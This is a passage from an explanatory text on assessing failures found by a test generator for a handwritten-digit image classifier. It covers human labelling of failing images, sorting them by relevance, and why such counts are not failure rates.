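For the 26 images that changed class, the network's answers still need to be compared with the classes people assign. Suppose they agree on 20 of the images. Those are false failures, but the other 6 are real mistakes, which brings the number of wrong answers on recognisable images to 68. If 5 of those 6 images could also occur in use, the number of relevant mistakes rises from 45 to 50.

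How much work it takes to find these mistakes depends on the question the assessors answer. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020), people saw an image with its label and said whether the pair was valid, which the researchers considered much simpler than choosing a label from scratch. Asking that question here would give the 62 directly, but someone would have to look at the other 38 images again to find the 6 mistakes.

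The last check should sort the failures without deleting any. The 14 unlikely images show where the training data are sparse, perhaps because the data include no grey paper. Running the validator first would save the assessors work without changing the final count of 31, since an image has to pass every check in any order. But nobody would have looked at the 14 images, so the developers would not know that the reader fails on forms their company accepts.

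The same 100 images can support other claims. The relevant count for robustness to the generator's changes is 62, whether or not a scanner could produce the images. A team testing a rejection step could start with the 12 unreadable images and the 17 from outside the conditions of use, then add ordinary digits to see how many the step wrongly rejects.

The counts are not failure rates, because the generator searched for failures. To estimate a failure rate, the company would need a random sample of the forms its customers send.
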